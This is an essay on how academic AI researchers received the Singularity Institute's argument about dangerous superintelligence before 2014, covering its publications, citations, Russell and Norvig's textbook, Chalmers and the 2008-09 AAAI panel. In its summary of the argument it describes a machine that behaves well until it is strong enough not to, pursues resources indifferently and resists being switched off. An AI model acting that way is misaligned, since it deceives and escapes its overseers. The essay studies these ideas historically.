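# How academic AI researchers responded to the Singularity Institute before 2014

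## The Singularity Institute and academic AI before 2014

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit. It argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could destroy humanity unless its designers had worked out beforehand how to give it the right goals. In January 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Its argument directly concerned AI researchers' work, but very few of them responded to it in print.

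In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that one might expect runaway machine intelligence to interest philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers a great deal, but that in practice it had not. He guessed that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off. Chalmers was friendly to the institute. He had spoken at its 2009 conference, and he thanked two of its people for comments on his paper. Even so, his footnote of academics who had discussed the subject lists only four: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, Douglas Hofstadter and Hans Moravec. It is harder to tell whether the other academics had never met the argument or had met it and thought it not worth a reply.

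### The organisation

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its early tax filings gave its mission as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute used "Friendly AI" to mean both an advanced AI whose goals are compatible with human interests and the theory of how to make one. In the institute's first years Yudkowsky, its main thinker throughout, came to believe that a very intelligent machine would not automatically follow human morality. The mission changed accordingly. From 2007 the institute spoke of "safe" and "stable" systems, and from 2010 it also wanted to foster a research community around the problem.

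The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. A year later it held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. The Summit became an annual public conference, and its speakers over the years included well-known roboticists such as Sebastian Thrun and Rodney Brooks. Michael Vassar was the institute's president from 2009 to 2012. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog on rationality and AI where much of the institute's thinking appeared. Luke Muehlhauser joined as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. During his tenure the institute gave up the Summit, changed its name and turned towards mathematical research.

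The Singularity Institute was very small. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute, which later reviewed his notes. According to the notes, the institute spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including about $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Both sides treated these figures as rough. Four people drew full-time salaries: Yudkowsky ($80,000), Vassar ($60,000), the chief operating officer Amy Willey (about $50,000) and the researcher Anna Salamon ($36,000). The institute also spent about $15,000 a month on a programme for visiting fellows, who mostly got room and board. Together, the salaries and the programme made up about four fifths of the budget.

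Not all of these few people were writing for AI researchers. Yudkowsky was turning his blog essays into two books on rationality, and Vassar was planning a panel of experts to sort out the literature on subjects such as diet. Salamon and Carl Shulman were responsible for getting the institute's ideas into academic publications, wherever they might fit, and a research fellow, Peter de Blanc, was trying to place a paper or two at a conference.

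Outsiders were more likely to come across the institute through blogs and conversation than through journals. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post prompted by repeated questions from followers, was written by someone who knew of the subject only from LessWrong, its sister blog Overcoming Bias and talking to Vassar.

The institute's name did not help its reception, because "singularity" had at least three meanings, which Chalmers lists from a taxonomy by Yudkowsky: ever-accelerating technological change (the inventor Ray Kurzweil's sense), a horizon past which nobody can predict (the novelist Vernor Vinge's), and a runaway growth of machine intelligence, which was the sense the institute cared about. From 2008, Singularity University also operated in the same part of California. *The Singularity Wars*, an insider's guide to the organisations around the institute, distinguishes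 the two but notes that Kurzweil, the driving force behind the university, was also active in the institute. A professor who dismissed "the Singularity people" may have had Kurzweil's forecasts in mind.

### The argument

The institute restated its case many times. Two short versions are Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). Put together, they come to roughly this:

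1. People can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can do. The institute gave no date. It said that nobody could be confident of AGI within a few decades and that nobody could rule it out either.
2. Designing AI is one of those intellectual tasks. A machine that does it well can improve its own design, and the improved machine can do it better still. The statistician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1965: a rapid rise in machine intelligence once machines can design better machines.
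3. Great intelligence does not bring humane goals with it. A mind can in principle combine enormous ability with almost any aim, including an aim as pointless as making as many paperclips as possible. The institute called this the orthogonality thesis.
4. Almost any aim gives a powerful machine a use for matter and energy, and people need those to live. The danger is therefore indifference, with no malice required. Such a machine might also behave well until it was strong enough not to have to, in which case good behaviour early on would prove little.
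5. Safe goals are hard to specify, and getting them nearly right is not enough. Tell a machine to make people happy and it may turn up the pleasure centres in their brains. The goals must also survive a very long series of changes that the machine makes to its own code. Basic research on such problems is slow, so people have to start on the theory of Friendly AI well before anyone builds AGI.

A critic could attack any of these steps, but the argument depends heavily on the speed in step 2. If machine intelligence rose slowly, engineers could watch early systems go wrong and correct them, as they do with other technologies, and step 5 would lose most of its urgency. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that the rate was hard to estimate, because each advance makes the next one easier to find, but the easiest advances get used up first. They expected the first effect to be stronger. They reasoned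 that by the time the right software existed, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it, and that humans, as the first species clever enough to produce a technological civilisation, are probably nowhere near the limit of intelligence.

Chalmers set out the first two steps more carefully than the institute had. He used "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long (within centuries), that AI+ will follow soon after (within decades), and that AI++ will follow soon after that. Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a war or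 a decision not to. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

So a researcher could accept every premise in Chalmers's version and still consider the matter a problem for later generations. His argument also ends at superintelligence, without addressing what goals such a machine would have. The institute's case for alarm is in steps 3 to 5.

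Chalmers also shows which well-known objections to AI bear on the argument. John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a machine could behave just as a person does and still have no mind. Chalmers allowed that they might be right, but replied that a machine that behaves superintelligently will transform the world even if it has no mind. An AI researcher who cited Searle against the institute would therefore not have addressed its claim.

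The institute mostly wanted researchers to work on theory. Yudkowsky and colleagues invited computer scientists to study programs that rewrite themselves while keeping their goals fixed, and pointed to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that changes its own code only in ways that are provably optimal under certain assumptions. Three years later MIRI described much of the remaining work as so basic that nobody could say how to do it even with infinite computing power, so there was no program to run and nothing to measure.

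### Academic AI and the AGI community

The Singularity Institute offered a theory of machines that did not exist yet, which was a poor fit for academic AI, meaning the researchers at universities and industrial laboratories who publish in the field's main conferences and journals. They worked largely on narrow problems where they could measure progress, and referees decided what was published. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Kiri Wagstaff (2012) complained to the International Conference on Machine Learning that papers kept testing new algorithms on "a handful of isolated benchmark data sets" and seldom asked whether the gains mattered to anyone else. She was arguing for reform and had reason to exaggerate, though she was addressing the same researchers she described. She wanted machine learning to reconnect with present-day science and society, so even a critic of the field's reliance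 on benchmarks was not asking for the kind of theory the institute offered.

Brooks (2018) thought that the goal of human-level intelligence had attracted most people to the field for its first sixty years, and that they were still nowhere near it because it is very hard. Researchers had also promised it before, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, collected examples in a review last updated in 2016. Moravec reported that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years. Other early researchers believed that anyone who understood how great chess is played would understand the core of human thought. Computers later beat the world chess champion, but this did not lead to general intelligence.

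Someone who knew this history had reason to be cautious about the next large claim. The institute replied, correctly, that past failures do not show that AI will never succeed, and by 2010 its papers were careful about dates. Yudkowsky had been less careful in a 1996 article, written before the institute existed, which used trends in computer hardware to predict a singularity by 2021. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete and dropped the argument, but a sceptic could still have found in it the kind of forecast that had embarrassed the field before.

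A much smaller group did work openly on general intelligence. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin did not coin the term "artificial general intelligence", but they popularised it with a 2007 book of that title, according to the EA Forum's *Artificial intelligence*. The AGI community, which has held its own conferences since 2008, was on the margins of academic AI.

The AGI community was also closely tied to the institute. Goertzel became the institute's director of research in 2007, and the following year it backed OpenCog, his project to build a general AI. De Blanc hoped to place his papers at the AGI community's conference. A dispute between Yudkowsky and Goertzel was therefore nearly an internal one, and it is poor evidence that academic AI had taken notice. AGI researchers had also already accepted step 1 of the argument, since they were trying to bring it about. A researcher improving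 a speech recogniser by two per cent had no obvious reason to think that the argument concerned her work.

### Four kinds of response

A researcher could respond to the institute in four ways that are worth keeping apart. The examples are invented.

- Unaware: she does not know the work. A professor of computer vision reads the vision conferences, where nobody mentions the institute, and has never heard of it.
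- Declined: she refuses to discuss the question. A roboticist gets an email asking how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, and writes back that she does not comment on speculation.
- Dismissed: she rejects the claim without addressing the arguments for it. Asked on the radio about superintelligent machines, a researcher says that this is science fiction and moves on to her new translation system.
- Answered: she addresses the arguments. A theorist writes that step 2 fails because, in every problem she has studied, each further gain costs ten times as much computation as the last, so that self-improvement would slow to a crawl.

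The theorist may be wrong, but she has picked out a step and given a reason that someone else can check. Another theorist could also answer by working through all five steps and endorsing them. One kind of response can hide another. For example, the roboticist may decline to comment because she privately dismissed the whole idea years ago.

All four can leave no public record. The vision professor writes nothing about the institute because she has never heard of it. The theorist may have explained her objection to a colleague but never written it up, since refuting an obscure organisation's unrefereed report does little for a career.

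A hypothetical example shows how little one can infer from a researcher's silence about the institute. Suppose 100 researchers have never heard of it, and another 100 have read its argument and found a flaw. All of the first group publish nothing about it, and so do 97 of the second. If a researcher is equally likely to be in either group, learning that she has published nothing raises the probability that she was unaware of the institute from 50 per cent to about 51. The result is the same if the second group agreed with the argument instead.

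We could infer more from researchers' silence if they usually replied in writing to claims they thought wrong, or if the institute's work had been so prominent that nobody in the field could have missed it. Otherwise we need some sign that a particular researcher had come across the work, and the most common sign in academia is a citation.

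## Who cited the institute's papers

The institute published very little in its first seven years, so researchers had little to cite. MIRI lists three items up to the end of 2007, all by Yudkowsky: *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) and a chapter in the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*. By the end of 2013 the total had reached 53. The table counts each item under the form in which it first appeared.

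| Type | 2001–2012 | 2013 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical reports, working papers, drafts and notes | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Preprints | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Conference papers | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Book chapters | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Journal articles | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 31 | 22 | 53 |

The 31 items up to 2012 are consistent with Muehlhauser's claim of "30+ research papers" in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). He also counted dozens of research articles on LessWrong. Some of the papers were only loosely connected to the institute. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had criticised the institute's theory, wrote two of the conference papers. One of the 2013 reports came out under the name of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford.

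Nine of the 14 conference papers went to conferences on computing and philosophy in 2009 and 2010. Four went to the AGI community's conference and one to a meeting in Pilsen. Of the four journal articles, two appeared in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, one in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and one in the philosophy journal *Topoi*. De Blanc, who in early 2011 hoped to place a paper or two at a conference, has two preprints and no conference paper.

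So an AI researcher could have read everything in the field's main journals and conference proceedings up to 2013 without coming across any item on the institute's list. This is good evidence that many researchers were unaware of the work, but it is not conclusive, because they could also have heard of it from colleagues, the press or blogs.

Most of the 2013 output can be left out. Eighteen of that year's 22 items were reports, working papers, drafts or notes. According to MIRI, seven brief technical reports came from one workshop in December, too late for anyone to cite them before 2014.

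### Whether a report was a publication

In 2010, commenters on LessWrong argued over whether the institute's papers counted as academic work. The argument started with a complaint that the institute had no public ties to mainstream institutions with relevant expertise. A defender pointed to the Singularity Summit's sponsors and partners, a web page of academic papers, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which was a partner in LessWrong.

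Another commenter replied that these were mostly research reports, and that a report becomes an academic publication when a reputable journal accepts it. Journals, the commenter said, provide some unbiased review, a place for critics to respond, a promise to keep the text available and an entry in the citation indexes. The commenter suggested that the Oxford institute might sponsor a journal for such work. The reply was that suitable journals already existed, including *Minds and Machines* and *Ethics and Information Technology*, and that the institute's people were preparing their current papers for submission.

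Both sides were partly right. Five of the ten items that MIRI lists for 2010 appeared in conference proceedings. The other five are still working papers, and neither of those two journals had published anything on the list by the end of 2013.

Even researchers who had something to say about a report on the institute's website were less likely to respond, because they couldn't publish a reply there as they could in a journal. If they found a mistake, they could expect, at best, an argument on LessWrong.

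One participant also recalled Yudkowsky saying that academics had not rejected his ideas, because he had never done the work of getting their attention. The quotation is second-hand and the belief was convenient for him, but it is consistent with the publication record.

### *Creating Friendly AI* and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*

Two of the institute's best-known early works were documents on its own website. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features and cognitive architecture that Yudkowsky thought a benevolent AI would need, and analysed how its psychology would differ from a human's. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, or CEV, he later proposed that the AI should aim, roughly, at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

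Chalmers referred readers in a footnote to *Creating Friendly AI* for a far more extensive treatment than his own of how to constrain an AI's values, and said it covered most of his section's issues in much more depth. But he credited the document to the institute without naming Yudkowsky and left it out of his reference list, so a citation index built from such lists would miss it. His list does include four other pieces by Yudkowsky, three of them web pages, but not CEV.

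CEV drew replies from people close to the AGI community. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), records several. Hibbard posted a critique of the "collective volition theory" on his university web page in 2005. Goertzel wrote in 2006 about how the complexity of the world limits AI friendliness, a year before he became the institute's director of research, and in 2010 he proposed a rival scheme on his blog, called "coherent aggregated volition". These replies appeared on personal web pages, so they were about as hard for an outsider to find as the work they addressed.

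People close to the institute cited both documents. Kaj Sotala worked for the institute, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had written papers with one of its associates. Their survey cites both documents and several LessWrong posts by Yudkowsky. The institute had issued an earlier version of the survey in 2013. It also published two working papers on CEV, one by Nick Tarleton in 2010 on CEV as an approach to machine ethics, and one by Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson in 2013 comparing CEV with ideal advisor theories, a family of views in moral philosophy.

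All of these citations came from philosophers, the AGI community or the institute's own circle. If academic AI researchers had taken up either document, someone would probably have published a paper testing one of the designs, or a referee would have asked an author to discuss CEV. The usual account of the institute's reception includes no such case, even though it comes largely from the institute's friends, who had every reason to mention one.

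### The 2008 chapter and the textbook

Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" fared better. It appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press book that Bostrom co-edited, so libraries bought the book and scholars could cite the chapter as a reputable source. The field's standard textbook cited the chapter a year later.

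The textbook is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Some 1,200 universities used it, according to the LessWrong post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, which reproduces the relevant passages from the third edition. Russell and Norvig mention the 2008 chapter twice. In their introduction they refer to it only briefly, noting that guaranteeing Friendly AI is "also a concern", citing Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and promising to return to the subject.

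They come back to it in chapter 26, where they discuss six risks of developing AI. Five of these, including unemployment and a loss of accountability, get a paragraph or two each. The sixth is that success in AI might mean the end of the human race, and it gets three and a half pages. Russell and Norvig describe three ways in which a machine could go wrong:

- It could misjudge the state of the world. A missile defence system might detect an attack that is not happening and launch a counterattack.
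- It could have the wrong goal. A machine built to minimise human suffering might work out that people always find some way to suffer, and that the best course is to have no people.
- It could learn its way into behaviour that nobody intended. Russell and Norvig consider this the most serious case and the only one peculiar to AI.

Russell and Norvig quote Good on the intelligence explosion and then turn to Yudkowsky. They report his view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. They also worry about fixed goals, since an AI built in 1800 with the morals of its time would today be fighting to bring back slavery. But an AI that can revise its morals might reason that people think it fine to kill insects because insects have primitive brains, and that it may therefore kill people,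 whose brains are primitive compared with its own. They cite Omohundro's example of a harmless-looking chess program that could endanger society, and conclude that a program able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if it is only meant to play chess.

They clearly use the institute's argument. Good's intelligence explosion, the harmless goal with harmful consequences and the badly specified goal correspond to steps 2, 4 and 5 of its case. Their discussion of Yudkowsky leaves out the speed of the explosion, on which the urgency of the case depends. But they consider reasons, add some of their own and reach a practical conclusion, which goes beyond dismissing the argument or citing it out of politeness.

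Russell and Norvig may have misrepresented Yudkowsky's view. They call the problem one of "mechanism design", to be addressed with "checks and balances". In economics, mechanism design means setting the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good result. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that Yudkowsky had never placed the difficulty there. Someone else suggested that Russell and Norvig were simplifying for beginners. The first commenter replied that they knew what the term meant, since the book spends about five pages on mechanism design in an earlier chapter, and that they had therefore either misread Yudkowsky or disagreed with him without saying so.

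The second possibility seems more interesting, because if Russell and Norvig were silently disagreeing in the standard textbook, almost nobody could recognise that as an answer. Their point about the morals of 1800 also has some force against the institute's hope that a program's goals would stay fixed while it rewrote itself. Yudkowsky had tried to deal with that problem in CEV, four years before the chapter came out, but Russell and Norvig discuss only the chapter.

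The institute's supporters were delighted. One commenter could think of no bigger boost to the legitimacy of Friendly AI. Four years after the edition came out, MIRI was still celebrating the passage as mainstream exposure in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013). This suggests that it had few other examples. The same post reports that Russell had organised a panel on the impacts of AI at the 2013 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main conferences. The panel included Joanna Bryson, Henry Kautz and Thrun.

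The textbook shows that the argument had reached academic AI, since two of the field's most prominent researchers had read Yudkowsky and told students about him. It is much weaker evidence about everyone else. The discussion comes in the second-last chapter of a very long book, and a lecturer with only one term could easily leave that chapter out. A reader who did reach it would see "Yudkowsky (2008)" cited and might never connect him with an institute in California.

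### Chalmers and the philosophers

Chalmers discussed the institute's ideas at greater length. His reconstruction of the intelligence explosion argument leaves out the question of goals, but he addresses it later in the same article, in a section on what values to build into a machine.

There he cites the 2008 chapter for the idea of a provably friendly AI, meaning one with a proof that it and every system it creates will always keep certain benign values. He thinks it optimistic to expect that anyone will first reach human-level AI by such a constrained route, though he accepts it as an ideal to aim for. He also suggests slowing the intelligence explosion by giving the first machines a strong aversion to building successors, which he does not claim is foolproof but which would give people time to study each generation before permitting the next.

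Chalmers then raises a difficulty for step 3, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. The claim fits David Hume's view that reason does not dictate what anybody should value, whereas Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion might also produce a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume without being certain, and he notes that even a Kantian might doubt that intelligence brings the right kind of rationality. An institute supporter could reply that it is too dangerous for humanity to rely on Kant being right. Chalmers still answers the argument fully, since he identifies a specific step, gives a reason against it and says how much weight he puts on that reason.

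The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* called for responses to Chalmers's article, which soon drew 26 contributions. Some engaged with the article in detail, and others pursued their own topics. Chalmers had acknowledged that his main themes were not new and that people outside academia had discussed them many times. Presented by a famous philosopher in a journal that asked for replies, these themes drew more published discussion in two years than the institute's web documents had drawn in nearly ten.

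Chalmers's reputation, the journal's invitation and his more cautious claims could each explain much of the difference, and the comparison concerns philosophy more than AI. It is still evidence against the view that the ideas were too plainly silly for any academic to spend time on.

Machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that make acceptable moral choices, is a smaller case. Among academics in neighbouring fields, its researchers had the most obvious reason to care about Friendly AI. Shulman and two colleagues presented two papers on machine ethics at a computing-and-philosophy conference in 2009, and Muehlhauser and Louie Helm contributed "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a Springer volume. MIRI counts four of that volume's 20 chapters as work by its researchers and associates.

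One of the four was a shortened version of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, and the book includes a commentary on it. The commentator reads Yudkowsky as saying that people should be neither terrified of superhuman AI nor naive about how hard it is to make a nice one. The commentator also picks out what Yudkowsky called the giant cheesecake fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a powerful intelligence will do something merely because it could. The commentator engaged seriously with the argument, but this was in a book about the singularity, so it does not show that people in machine ethics were citing the institute in their ordinary work.

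### What a count would tell us

Present-day citation totals are of little use for judging how often a work was cited before 2014, because they include later citations. For example, the Australian National University's research portal lists 427 citations for Chalmers's article and gives no date for the figure.

A citation count as of December 2013 would be better, but it would still need careful interpretation. In any field, people cite unrefereed work less than refereed work. Indexes may not cover it, literature searches may miss it, and authors may worry about how referees will react to it. A fair test would compare *Creating Friendly AI* with other long web documents by authors without university posts, most of which would also have few citations. Comparing it with an article in a leading AI journal would mostly measure the difference between journals and websites.

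A low citation count also doesn't show whether researchers were unaware of a work or dismissed it, since both groups can leave it uncited. People sometimes cite work to reject it, but usually when they expect their readers to know it already.

High citation counts can also mislead. An index would count Russell and Norvig's passing reference in their introduction the same way as their discussion in chapter 26 or a citation by one of the institute's own employees. Roytburg and Miller (2025) decided against using citations for similar reasons when they measured the distance between two research communities in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They considered citation data a noisy and imperfect signal of how researchers receive each other's ideas, so they counted joint authorship instead.

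Co-authorship would not have helped much before 2014, when the institute's people wrote mainly with one another and a few allies. We learn more about that period by reading the handful of known citations than by counting them.

### After 2014

In 2015, by contrast, *AI Magazine* published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a list of research topics by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. It grew out of a conference that year and accompanied an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. *Research Priorities* names MIRI as a group whose approaches others might extend or criticise, and cites at least eight papers by its researchers. These papers cover self-modifying systems that have to reason about their own reliability, decision theory, uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs, giving machines human values, and "corrigible" systems, which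 do not resist being switched off or altered.

Six of those eight papers were the institute's own technical reports. The other two came from workshops of the AAAI, one of the field's main scientific societies. So the handicap described in the 2010 argument about research reports was real, but it did not rule out citation. Researchers such as Russell cited the institute's unrefereed reports once they knew the group and thought its problems worth working on.

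All eight papers also date from 2014 or 2015. By then the institute had moved from broad arguments about catastrophe to narrower mathematical problems, which a computer scientist can cite in a list of open questions without endorsing a view of the future. Russell and colleagues rely on Omohundro and Bostrom when discussing the danger itself. Oxford University Press had published Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

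Some of the people involved in the paper already had ties to the institute. Daniel Dewey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the Singularity Institute lists his 2011 conference paper among its own publications. Janos Kramar, whom the authors thank for major input to the first draft, had co-written one of the institute's 2010 papers. The authors also thank Muehlhauser and Hibbard, along with Tom Dietterich, Eric Horvitz, Leslie Kaelbling and Bart Selman, who were well-known figures in academic AI. Several of the institute's old allies had never before appeared in print alongside such prominent researchers.

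The institute had two papers at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence and one in the 2018 proceedings of what is now NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference. Before 2014 it had none at conferences of that kind.

By the 2020s, AI safety was a regular subject at the main conferences. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve venues between 2020 and 2025. They filtered the papers by keyword and then with a language model, and classed 2,874, just under 3 per cent, as purely about safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that 97.1 per cent of a sample of 2,182 safety papers appeared at machine-learning and language-processing venues. The sample consists of conference papers, so the figure could be different if blog posts and preprints were included.

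Papers published without peer review are still an important part of AI safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to AI safety, and had to add preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to get a fair sample. LessWrong commenters argued about publishing this way in 2010, but it is now normal in a much larger and better-funded field.

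The safety work that academic AI took in also differs from what the institute asked for. In the *Whose Safety?* sample, about a third of the papers are on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and about a fifth are on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Nearly 94 per cent of the papers rely on automated metrics. These researchers have systems to run and scores to report, neither of which the institute could offer in 2005.

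All three studies compare AI safety research with AI ethics, the field concerned with matters such as bias and accountability, so it remains unclear how often the rest of AI cites safety research. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score each paper on how far it engaged with the other field, from never addressing it to making it the central topic. They combined this with a score for how far the paper joined the two fields' ideas, and classed 95.4 per cent of papers as disengaged. Two groups that work on neighbouring problems, often at the same conferences, can evidently ignore each other for years, even when neither is obscure or short of refereed papers.

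Roytburg and Miller trace the history of AI safety back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. For Yudkowsky, they cite a 2025 book.

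## The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2008–2009

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel of leading academics to consider how AI might affect society in the long run. Over several months, they discussed whether machines might one day design ever better machines and whether people might lose control of them, both of which were subjects the institute worked on. In August 2009 the panel's chairs reported scepticism about both possibilities. They did not mention the institute, Yudkowsky or Friendly AI.

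### The study and its members

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and AAAI's president at the time, commissioned the study and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. He told The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that AAAI would have had to make some statement eventually, because technology enthusiasts and people worried about intelligent machines were getting louder. So he was responding to public talk rather than to a new laboratory result.

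Under the terms of reference, which are still on AAAI's website, the panelists were to consider when and how AI might succeed, including the prospect of machines that surpass human abilities. They were to review and respond to concerns about the loss of human control, and to separate myths from possible realities in their report. They were also to think about policies that might constrain autonomous systems. The terms name Good as a writer on the intelligence explosion and Vinge as someone who followed him. Panelists who kept closely to these instructions would have had to address much of the institute's argument, even if they had read only Good.

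AAAI lists 25 panelists, including the two chairs. Among them were Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, Barbara Grosz of Harvard, Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Sebastian Thrun. None of the 25 came from the institute, though Thrun was one of the roboticists who spoke at its Singularity Summits. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended either. They had a stake in the matter, having just published a book on machine ethics, but their point was fair because the study had a subgroup on ethics. Machine ethics researchers were also the academics most likely to have told the others about Friendly AI.

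The panelists worked in three subgroups. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, led the subgroup on pace, concerns and control. Milind Tambe's subgroup was to examine the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz's was to examine ethical and legal questions. By the time the chairs wrote their report, Tambe's subject had narrowed to "shorter-term challenges". The report therefore contains no estimate of when anyone might build human-level AI, although the terms of reference had included timing.

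The panelists began their discussions by email and telephone in the middle of 2008, then met for a weekend in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AAAI gives the dates as 21 and 22 February, and its group photograph shows 19 of the 25 members. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, insisted that the two meetings had little else in common. The biologists had faced an urgent problem and had recently suspended their experiments. AI had been progressing gracefully by comparison, and its own researchers often found the pace disappointing.

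The panelists presented their findings in a one-hour session on 15 July 2009 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists the speakers besides the chairs as Dietterich, Mitchell, David Parkes, Edwina Rissland, Tambe and Waltz. The list includes the leaders of two subgroups but not McAllester, who led the subgroup on control, so he probably did not speak.

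The chairs' report followed in August. It is only a few pages long, and they called it an interim report because the panel had not yet issued its final one. Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted it in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the Springer volume to which several of the institute's people contributed, and the abstract still described the final report as forthcoming. AAAI's page on the study now has the chairs' report, the slides from Pasadena and a link to the New York Times article. Microsoft's entry for the study, *Asilomar Study on Long-Term AI Features*, mentions only "highlights". When Horvitz wrote about the panel in 2014, and Grosz in 2015, both referred readers to the AAAI page. It seems safe to conclude that no final report appeared.

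### What the chairs reported

Most of the report is unrelated to the institute. Horvitz and Selman wrote warmly about AI in medicine, transport and education. Tambe's subgroup wanted more research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on smooth handovers between people and automated systems. Waltz's subgroup asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did unexpected damage, and how people would react to machines that appear to have feelings.

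McAllester's subgroup dealt with what the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, call the concerns of lay people. Its members complained that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwell on radical outcomes and overlook everyday opportunities and problems. Horvitz and Selman write that Kurzweil and others expect utopia, in the form of a technological singularity, while other people expect catastrophe. Their only examples of the catastrophic view are popular novels and films about robots that escape control.

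This way of sorting opinions left out the institute's position. The institute expected an intelligence explosion, as Kurzweil did, and thought it could end in catastrophe, as in the films. But it had written an argument for why the danger was real, and Oxford University Press had published a version of it the year before. Someone who knew the subject only from the panel's report would conclude that nobody had made such an argument outside fiction.

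The panel's verdict comes in a single sentence. Horvitz and Selman report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They follow it with three recommendations:

- More research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computational systems, so that fewer of them do unexpected things. The panelists broadly shared this view.
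- More research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of it. Only some of the panelists asked for this. The chairs add that technical work would probably improve understanding of how likely such events are and what risks they carry.
- Outreach to people and organisations about the low likelihood of radical outcomes, explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

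The first recommendation was close to what the institute wanted. A theory of Friendly AI would have to include a way to prove that a program will behave as intended, and computer scientists who work on verification already have some of the tools. The institute's problem was harder because its program would also rewrite itself, but these researchers could have moved to it without changing fields.

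The other two recommendations fit together badly. The panelists wanted to tell the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, but some of them also thought that nobody had defined the term well enough to study it. People can reasonably consider a vague idea improbable. I might doubt that a "revolution in transport" is coming next year without asking for a definition, based on my general impression of how transport changes. But I would be overreaching if I organised a campaign on that basis to reassure people who had a specific mechanism in mind.

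### Whether the panelists had reasons

Horvitz and Selman refer to "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but never give it. They come closest when they compare AI with the biologists' situation in 1975, writing that the biologists' problem had been more urgent because AI had progressed gracefully and rather slowly. A reader could turn this into an argument against the intelligence explosion: progress has been slow for fifty years, so it will probably stay slow, and researchers will have plenty of time to notice and correct mistakes.

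The institute's answer was that slow progress by human researchers is compatible with fast progress once machines can do AI research themselves. A sceptic could reply that fifty years of human research are the only data anyone has, and that the institute was asking people to set them aside because of a conjecture. It would have been useful to have this debate in public. The panelists may have had it privately at Asilomar, but the report includes neither side.

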